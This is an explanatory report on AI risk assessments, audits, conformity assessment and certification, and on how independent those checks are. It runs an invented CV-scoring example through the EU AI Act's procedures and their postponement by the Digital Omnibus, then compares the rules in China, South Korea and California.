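# AI risk assessments, audits and certification: how independent they are and how often they are used

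## What are AI risk assessments, audits and certificates?

AI risk assessments, audits and certificates are ways of checking an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation behind it, before and during use. The system may be ordinary software that ranks job applicants or flags welfare claims for investigation, or a general-purpose model that answers questions and writes code for the public. Some checks are just a form that a company fills in about its own product. In others, an outside firm reads the company's records, tests the system and interviews staff. Governments increasingly require or recommend such checks, and companies also buy them to reassure customers.

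The terms "risk assessment", "audit" and "certificate" come from older fields such as product testing, aviation and accounting, and people who work on AI use them loosely. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents for audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. They write that in aviation, such an audit has an external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the level where the fault would arise. Much of what people call an AI audit doesn't meet conditions like these. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the usual British term for all of this work, as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

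One reason to bring in outsiders is that a developer knows far more about its system than the buyer, the regulator or the public does, and gains from a favourable result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that safety teams at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. Careless developers can also make the same claims as careful ones while spending less on precautions. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some details should stay confidential and many others take expertise to interpret. There is some evidence that outsiders help. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But outsiders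 usually see less than staff do, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that AI firms are reluctant to grant access to their models.

### The checks, applied to one hiring tool

In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The tool runs on a language model that the company rents from a larger developer. A hospital group buys the tool to shortlist nurses. The software company is the provider, and the hospital group, which uses the tool, is the deployer.

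The provider begins with a **risk assessment**, a structured judgement of what harm the tool could do, how likely and how severe that harm is, and what the company will do about it. Its staff might note that the tool could give lower scores to people with career breaks, or that an applicant could hide instructions to the language model in white text. They rate each risk and propose a remedy. The resulting document, often a risk register, is internal, and a customer or regulator sees it only on request, if at all.

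The hospital group then carries out an **impact assessment**. This is also a risk assessment, but it focuses on the people and rights that the system affects. The organisation using the system usually does the work. ISO (2025), the international standards body, gives guidance in ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing effects on individuals, groups and society. The hospital's staff would ask who applies for nursing posts, whether a person reads the CVs that score badly, and how a rejected applicant can object. They can write their report without running the tool. The report goes to the hospital's managers, and a public body may publish a summary.

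An **evaluation** tests what a model or system does or can do, so it involves running the model or system. For example, the provider's engineers or an outside laboratory might give a system that scores CVs 2,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's first name, then compare the scores. They produce a test report, which the provider may keep private, but no verdict. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a test, which yields information about whether a product meets a requirement, from the formal statement that it does.

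To get a verdict, the provider needs an **audit**, which checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Suppose the criterion is that men and women with equal qualifications must receive average scores within two points of each other. An outside firm reads the engineers' report, repeats part of the test, samples the scores in the hospital's logs and interviews whoever set the cut-off. Brundage and colleagues say an audit report on a frontier developer should contain the scope, the conclusion and the reasoning behind it, the conditions under which it stays valid, recommended fixes, and an assurance level, which grades how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The same list suits a hiring tool. The company's board and executives would read the full text, while customers and applicants would get a redacted version or a summary.

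To sell the tool in the European Union, the provider will also need a **conformity assessment**, a procedure for showing before sale that a product meets legal requirements. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Its duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a law firm's guide to the amendments that postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by late July 2026. The provider signs a declaration and keeps a technical file, which the authorities, but not job applicants, can ask to see. For some high-risk systems, the assessment is made by a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state. The term is much broader outside EU law. ISO's general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000 (2020), applies it to any demonstration that something fulfils specified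 requirements, including testing and certification.

**Certification** is a third party's written statement that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The hospital group would learn something about the provider's procedures from a certificate against it, but nothing directly about whether the tool scores men and women alike. Certifiers of management systems publish lists of the organisations they have certified, with the scope of each certificate, but the audit report behind a certificate need not be public.

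**Accreditation** is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. It does not assess the tool itself. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, would examine the certifier, and the hospital group could then look the certifier up in a UKAS directory, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

### How the checks depend on one another

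The hospital group relies on the certificate because a certifier has reviewed an audit. That audit is useful because the auditor compared test results with a standard. The group can trust the certifier because an accreditation body has examined it. The certificate therefore depends on a standard, an assessor, a report and someone who oversees the assessor, and a weakness in any of them affects the rest.

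The standard is the easiest part to overlook. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe and relies on a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. A standard for hiring tools that covered sex bias but not disability bias would have the same defect, however careful the certifier. The UK government found in September 2025 that technical standards for AI were still developing, so it was unclear what requirements AI systems and the firms assessing them should have to meet. It also found that no UKAS-accredited organisation was issuing any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

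The top level of oversight relies on self-declaration. Accreditation bodies themselves declare that they comply with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, though peer review by similar organisations adds some confidence.

### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies checks by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. A provider's tests of its own tool are first-party checks. If the hospital group tries the tool on last year's applicants before buying it, that is a second-party check, because the group has an interest as a user. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

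A check done by an outsider is not always third-party. If a company hires a consultant to do an internal audit and controls the work, ISO classes the audit as first-party. An external firm that audits suppliers on behalf of a purchaser is doing a second-party audit. ISO lists regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second parties, while NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* puts government in its own category. Some outsiders only help with a developer's own testing, by providing extra expertise or staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts this as one use of third parties and calls it "supplementation".

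Who does the assessment tends to depend on the risk. Carnahan and Phelps explain that suppliers generally declare for themselves that a product meets the requirements when a faulty product would do little harm, or when the authorities can punish the seller or take the product off the market. But for children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires testing by an independent third party.

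### Compulsory, voluntary and in between

A law can make checks compulsory, as Illinois did in July 2026 when it required large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by independent third parties from 2028. California chose a voluntary scheme that September. The state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies with recognised expertise in assessing AI systems, but no developer or user of AI has to engage one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws and adds that the need for an outside check depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. For example, the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the screening may warrant an outside check.

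Many checks are officially voluntary, but a company needs them to get something it wants, such as a label or a contract. Manufacturers don't have to join ENERGY STAR, the US government's labelling programme for energy efficiency, but those that want the label need a certificate from a third party. Similarly, ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065 are voluntary international standards, but a laboratory has to comply with both to be recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Buyers can also set such conditions. If the hospital group accepts bids only from certified suppliers, the certificate is conditionally mandatory, because a provider can decline it only by giving up the contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits of frontier AI in their procurement requirements. A count of "voluntary" audits therefore means little unless we also know what the companies would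 have lost by refusing.

### Five questions about independence

An assessor can formally be a third party and still depend on the company it examines. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, data and model access.

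Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat independence as a matter of degree. Their scale for the auditor's position starts with self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, and then a separate organisation that the auditee (the organisation under audit) pays. Most third-party audits of algorithms are of this last kind. An assessor whom somebody else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access, ranks higher still. The scale is useful, but it combines arrangements that can occur separately in practice, so it helps to ask about each one.

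| Question | Hiring tool: a dependent arrangement | A more independent one |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The provider, after sounding out several firms | A regulator, or the buyer |
| Who pays? | The provider, directly | A common fund or a public body |
| Who sets the scope? | The provider, which asks only about sex bias | The assessor, or a standard that the provider did not write |
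| Who grants access? | The provider, for as long as it wishes | A law or contract that the provider cannot revoke |
| Who controls publication? | The provider, which approves the text | The assessor, who removes only genuine secrets |

Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier AI developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. That means the answer on nearly every row is "dependent". Who chooses the auditor matters because a company free to pick may look for a lenient one. How much to publish is harder to settle, since secrecy is sometimes justified. Buck, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, writes in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that an assessor may draw a public conclusion from private evidence without stating the facts behind it. Readers then have to take the assessor's word that things look acceptable.

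Independence in one respect does not make up for dependence in another. Adan and colleagues observe that an evaluator may be free to publish but rely on computing resources that somebody could withdraw next month. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design of the tests but not the computing, funding and model access the tests relied on were never more than partly independent. Work was divided in a similar way in an international exercise in 2025. Researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

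### Four parts of rigour

An independent assessor can still do poor work. A high independence grade on a badly designed audit gives "only well-attested irrelevance", as Ghanem and Al-Bander put it. Rigour depends on the criteria, evidence, method and follow-up.

The criteria are what the assessor measures against, and they must be specific enough that a system could fail them. "The hiring tool is fair" is too vague, but "average scores for men and women differ by no more than two points" can be tested. Even that may be the wrong thing to measure if the hospital interviews only the top ten applicants, because the gap among them could be much wider. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define their own metrics, rather than only confirm results on measures the company picked.

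Assessments differ in what evidence the assessor saw and where it came from. The UK government lists what an assessor may need: the limits of the system's intended use, training data and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of monitoring and updates, and documents on how the company governs the system. Firms may withhold these to protect commercial secrets, or because they do not appreciate the risks. Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence that others produced. An auditor who reruns the paired-CV test generates facts, while one who only reads the engineers' report inherits any mistakes the engineers made. Logs that the provider could have altered are even weaker evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander score evidence from 0 to 3 and give such logs a 1. They grade an audit by its lowest score, so an audit that uses these logs rates no higher than 1, whoever pays for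 it. Davis and colleagues stress that the evidence must also match the level of the system where the fault arises. For example, testing only the rented language model would miss a bias that arises from the hospital's cut-off.

The main methodological doubt is whether a test measures what the assessor wants it to. The CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from a US civil liberties group, calls such tests notoriously difficult to construct and adds that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system. As a safeguard, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, recommends reporting enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit a finding to the version, setting and uses that the assessor examined, so a good result on nurses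 in one hospital group would not carry over to warehouse staff elsewhere.

Follow-up covers whether anyone fixes the faults and whether anyone checks again. Product certifiers call the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid "surveillance". The US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace, check them, and report each year on any failures and what they did about them. AI systems change faster than radios, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model or the software around it. If the larger developer replaces the language model under the hiring tool in May, an April audit covers a version that the hospital group no longer uses.

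## How does the European Union check high-risk AI, and who does the checking?

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that sells the hospital group its hiring tool will assess the tool itself, and no outside body has to examine it before sale. The same rule applies to most uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Outside bodies will check some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that they already inspect, such as medical devices. General-purpose models have separate rules and a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but none of the checks on high-risk systems is compulsory yet because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

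### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies if the AI is a product covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. The laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as benefits, credit and insurance), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

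However, Article 6(3) lets the provider declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. A program that spots duplicate job applications could qualify, but the CV-scoring tool could not because it profiles people, which always makes a listed system high-risk.

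Nobody has to approve a provider's declaration that its system is not high-risk. The provider writes down its reasoning before sale, shows it to a national authority on request, and enters the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Omnibus, would have abolished the database entry. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and settled on a simplified entry. The final text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, removes two items from the form, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders will generally be able to see that a company has exempted its system and on which ground, but they won't see its reasoning.

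Companies have also had to wait for guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026 but missed the date, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. *EU AI Act* (2026), a June note from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, describes a draft of the guidelines.

### Internal control, where the provider assesses itself

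The procedures are in Article 43 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the Act, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas must follow "internal control", which involves no notified body. For the hiring tool, the steps under Annex VI and the related articles are as follows:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, complies with Article 17.
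2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It checks that the way it developed the tool, and its monitoring after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

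The provider then keeps the file for ten years. This is a first-party check throughout.

A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

### When a notified body is needed

The remaining area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorising people by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. Providers can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards (European standards with a special legal status) or common specifications (which the Commission can issue where standards are missing). A provider must go to a notified body if neither exists, if it has followed a standard only in part, or if it has not applied available specifications. When the Commission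 has accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part.

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body and submits documentation on its quality management system and its product. The body examines both. It can access the provider's training and testing data, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own. It may also inspect the trained model and its parameters, but only if other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. If the AI system passes, the body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems, and then carries out periodic audits.

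This check is much more demanding than internal control, though the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) does the notified body's job. The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of third-party assessments for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms, which already undergo audits under the Digital Services Act. The Commission will delegate these assessments to notified bodies, but the provider will still pay them directly.

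| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven Annex III areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

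### AI inside medical devices and other products

The manufacturer of an AI program that reads X-rays follows the medical-device rules, and the notified body that examines the device also checks it against the AI Act, so there is no separate AI procedure. Under the amended Article 43, this check covers the quality management system, and the body has the same access to data and models as in a biometrics case.

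Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for the amendments, confirms that a high-risk AI component does not by itself mean that a product needs third-party assessment.

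The Omnibus also narrowed the range of AI that counts as high-risk. AI that only assists the user or improves performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act's main high-risk rules no longer cover machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that the system will be ready. It expects member states to be able to start designating bodies under the AI Act in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks. Its members earn fees from this work, so they have a reason to want an easier designation process, but they are also well placed to know how long designation takes. Bodies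 that already assess medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

### Harmonised standards and why their lateness matters

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for a hiring tool. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail.

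According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that complies with the standard benefits from a **presumption of conformity**, which means that authorities who think the system breaks the law have to prove it. Without the presumption, the provider would have to show that the system complies. Providers can demonstrate compliance in some other way, but they then lose this presumption.

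The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The first was EN 18286, on quality management systems. Its draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment on 30 October 2025. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *prEN 18286*, listed January 2027 as the publication date, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its reference in the Official Journal to 14 October. Providers can therefore rely on it.

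EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for what it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) ties the standard especially to Article 17, which covers quality management. A provider that follows the standard can presume that its procedures are adequate, but not that its hiring tool is accurate or free of bias. The provider can't use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute, because the Commission found that its goals and definitions don't match what Article 17 requires.

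If standards are late, the hiring company can still assess itself, but without an agreed benchmark, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about similar tools. New biometric systems will have to go to notified bodies, of which there may be few, if the missing standards or common specifications are not ready when the duties begin. EN 18286 alone does not entitle a provider to choose internal control, because it does not cover the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy.

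Self-assessing providers will measure themselves against these standards, so it matters who writes them. Experts join the drafting committee through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not draft. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about this work, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

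### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Conformity assessment covers the product, and Article 27 adds an impact assessment by some of the organisations that use it. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must do one for high-risk uses in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. The duty also covers any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital group that uses an AI tool to shortlist nurses would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool to shortlist cashiers would not.

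The hospital group must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool. It describes:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the tool
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer
- how staff will oversee the tool
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, but has to update anything that has changed.

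The group then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, normally on a questionnaire that the AI Office will design. It doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. Public authorities also put a summary of their findings in the EU database, but law enforcement, migration and border authorities register in a section that the public can't see. An applicant for a nursing job might read a public hospital's summary, but would have no right under Article 27 to the full document. A private company that must do an assessment has no duty to publish a summary.

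Many of these organisations must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law. The Omnibus lets them refer to it, or copy the relevant parts, instead of answering the same question twice. However, a privacy assessment may contain little about, for example, whether rejected applicants can get a decision overturned.

### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in products. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

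The regulation's recitals, which set out the official reasons, attribute the change of dates to delays in preparing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties should begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by the present dates at the latest. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the change would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, disputed that they were only technical.

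The number of assessors and regulators now in place is unclear. The official documents on the delay say both were designated late but give no totals. Digital Watch reported in early 2026 that several member states had yet to designate their enforcement bodies. The list of codes that defines which kinds of AI each notified body may assess became law only with the Omnibus. If Team-NB is right that designation can't begin before 2027, no bodies had been designated for medical AI by December 2026.

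The delay also increases the number of systems that may never undergo a conformity assessment. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the design later changes significantly. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without an assessment. Software that providers update often may lose the exemption, depending on which changes regulators regard as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

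### The dispute over self-assessment

The Act itself gives lawmakers' reasons for relying on providers. The European Commission's *Recital 125* acknowledges that third-party assessment is important for complex and risky systems. But existing certifiers are experienced in product safety, and the Annex III uses carry different kinds of risk. A firm that can test a lift's brakes may not know how to test a benefits algorithm for discrimination. The recital therefore limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase".

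As early as 2021, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to make third-party assessment the general rule for high-risk AI. The certifiers' inexperience is a good reason to wait, but a weaker one for keeping the current arrangement indefinitely. The Act lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but the Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Certifiers have little reason to hire and train people for assessments that nobody is obliged to buy, so the capacity may not appear until the Commission commits to requiring them. There will also be no record of how well internal control works until providers have used it for some time after December 2027.

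Self-declaration is normal for products, and a notified body doesn't guarantee safety, as past failures with medical devices have shown. But one usual reason for allowing self-declaration is that a faulty product would do little harm, which hardly applies to systems the law calls high-risk. The case for internal control therefore depends mainly on enforcement. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of providers' duties. However, an authority first has to notice a problem, and rejected job applicants, who might have alerted it, can't see the provider's technical file.

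Much of the argument during the Omnibus negotiations was about a provider's right to declare a listed system not high-risk. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, backed the plan to drop registration of these systems. They also wanted the high-risk duties to apply only from a year after the standards were in place. Civil-society groups wrote to lawmakers in February 2026 demanding that registration stay, and the data protection authorities and a European doctors' association also opposed its removal. Niestadt reports that even the European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body that broadly supported the Omnibus, said a provider's decision should not remain purely internal.

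The companies have some grounds to complain about costs. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that compliance would cost a company at most €10,000, but in 2025 it accepted that several of its estimates might be too low. Small firms asked mostly for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. But cost is a weaker argument against registration, because a provider has to write down its reasons for claiming an exemption anyway. Publishing a summary would add little work and give journalists, researchers and competitors a chance to challenge a doubtful exemption before a regulator reviews it.

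## What do other countries require of companies, or recommend to them?

Outside the EU, the law rarely requires a company to let an outsider check its AI system. The main exception is China, where providers of public chatbots and similar services must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. South Korea and California require companies to assess risks themselves. Colorado enacted a similar duty in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia, India and the US federal government rely mainly on voluntary guidance. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park 2026), a law review article on the Korean act, describes a general move towards lighter regulation since about 2025. Canada's AI bill, for instance, lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

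### Filing and testing before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has run a register of algorithms since March 2022. It began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or news that a user sees. Interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, according to China Daily, extended the system to generative AI. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would cover a chatbot that advises job seekers, but probably not a CV-scoring tool sold only to employers.

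The provider does the first round of testing, with its own staff or a firm it hires. It follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, ranging from subversion of the state to discrimination and theft of trade secrets. Reviewers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer. CAC officials then question the model themselves before they approve the filing.

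These criteria are specific enough that a service can fail them, unlike the EU's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But they mostly concern what a chatbot may say, and much of that is political. A hospital can learn very little from a pass about whether the same model would score nurses fairly. The CAC publishes each approved service's name and filing number but not its test results.

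Companies use this system routinely. The CAC approved 446 generative AI services in 2025, which brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* records a total of 796 by 28 February 2026. Another 481 applications had gone through a lighter procedure, registration with a local office, because they use a model that somebody has already filed. This avoids repeated testing of the model, but the local office may miss faults that the application introduces. The totals leave out services that failed or never applied, so we can't calculate a pass rate or a compliance rate.

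Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down services that skip the filing, particularly those with many users or illegal content. AI companion services that reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, now also need a security assessment, and app stores must check that a service complies before they list it.

### Compulsory self-assessment

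South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. California's rules, issued by the state's privacy agency, took effect three weeks earlier and apply to for-profit businesses above certain size or data-use thresholds.

The Korean act's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the opening articles, lists the areas this covers, including hiring, loans, medical devices, transport, drinking water and decisions by public bodies. California's rules on automated decisions cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

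In both places, the company judges whether its system is covered, and the answer depends heavily on human involvement. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that under the Korean guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority reviews its output, rather than simply approving it, and makes the final decision. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the ministry's answer does not bind the courts.

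California's test is similar. Its automated-decision rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*). If a hospital group automatically rejects every job applicant who scores below 60, it must assess the tool. If its recruiters read each CV alongside the score, it may not have to, unless another trigger applies, such as the use of sensitive personal data. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the agency narrowed the rules after critics said it was exceeding its powers.

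The exemption is reasonable if the reviewers are willing to overrule the software. But a company has an interest in believing that they are, and no one outside the company has to confirm this beforehand.

#### What the company must assess

A Korean company with a high-impact system must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human supervision, and documents that prove all this. According to Eichen, under the guidelines the developer looks for risks that arise in design, data and training, while the business that offers the AI service looks for risks in its own setting, for example from misuse or a vulnerable group of users. That business can adopt much of the developer's work if it has not materially changed the system.

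The Korean impact assessment, which covers people's fundamental rights, is a weaker requirement because companies only "shall endeavor" to do one, in Park's translation. They have some commercial incentive to do so, since state agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed. A company can reuse documents from an EU fundamental rights assessment or from its work on ISO/IEC 42001.

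In California, the business uses the assessment to weigh the risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits to consumers, itself and the public. It must give a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too general. It must also record the minimum personal information it needs, the logic of the automated system and its limitations, how it will use the output, and what safeguards it plans. The possible harms include discrimination, economic loss and psychological harm as well as data breaches. A vendor that trained its tool on personal data must give the business the facts it needs for the assessment.

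A business must assess a new activity before starting it. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. It must review each assessment every three years, and within 45 days of a material change. Each monthly update that made the hiring tool more likely to discriminate would therefore require a new version of the assessment.

#### Who does the work and who sees it

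Neither jurisdiction requires an outside assessor. Korean companies must appoint risk overseers who are functionally independent of the development team, but these can be employees. Park reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the Korean government in 2025 not to mandate external certification or verification.

California's rules give the people who want the project to go ahead an even larger role in the assessment. Employees whose job is to take part in the processing must contribute, and the person who approves the assessment must have a say in whether the activity starts. This makes sense for a planning exercise, because these people know the system and can change it, but it is a poor design for an independent check. The business may consult bias experts, consumers or advocacy groups, but doesn't have to.

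The same package of rules includes a much stricter check for cybersecurity, which does not apply to automated decisions about people. Businesses whose data processing poses a significant security risk need a yearly audit by a qualified and independent auditor, who may not rely mainly on what managers assert. The auditor may be an employee, but must then report to an executive who is not responsible for cybersecurity. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), the largest businesses must certify by April 2028 that they have completed an audit.

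A Korean company must publish the main points of its risk management, explanation and user protection plans on its website, and name a person responsible. The ministry can ask for the full file, which the company keeps for five years.

The public will learn less from California's assessments. By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many they did in 2026 and 2027 and what kinds of activity and data these covered, and an executive must attest that the information is true. A previous draft would have required a short version of each assessment. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full report within 30 days. Francis and Gluck point out that a business must identify the negative impacts and benefits but does not have to document them in this report, so a regulator could receive a list of safeguards without the harms they are supposed to prevent.

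#### Penalties and the people left out

The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is trivial for a large company. The ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend a service. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports a grace period of at least one year for both investigations and fines, so no fines are likely before late January 2027. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary on the decree, quotes the ministry describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". California can fine a business about $2,700 for each violation, or about $8,000 if it is intentional. These fines could add up quickly when a system has been used on thousands of people.

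Park's main criticism of the Korean act is that it mostly protects the wrong people. The act requires companies to inform and protect "users", who under the ministry's rules include businesses that deploy an AI system. On that reading, the hospital group that buys a hiring tool could be a protected user, while the nurse it rejects is only an "affected person". The impact assessment is the only measure aimed at affected people, and companies only have to attempt it. A presidential council has called for amendments to correct the act's structure.

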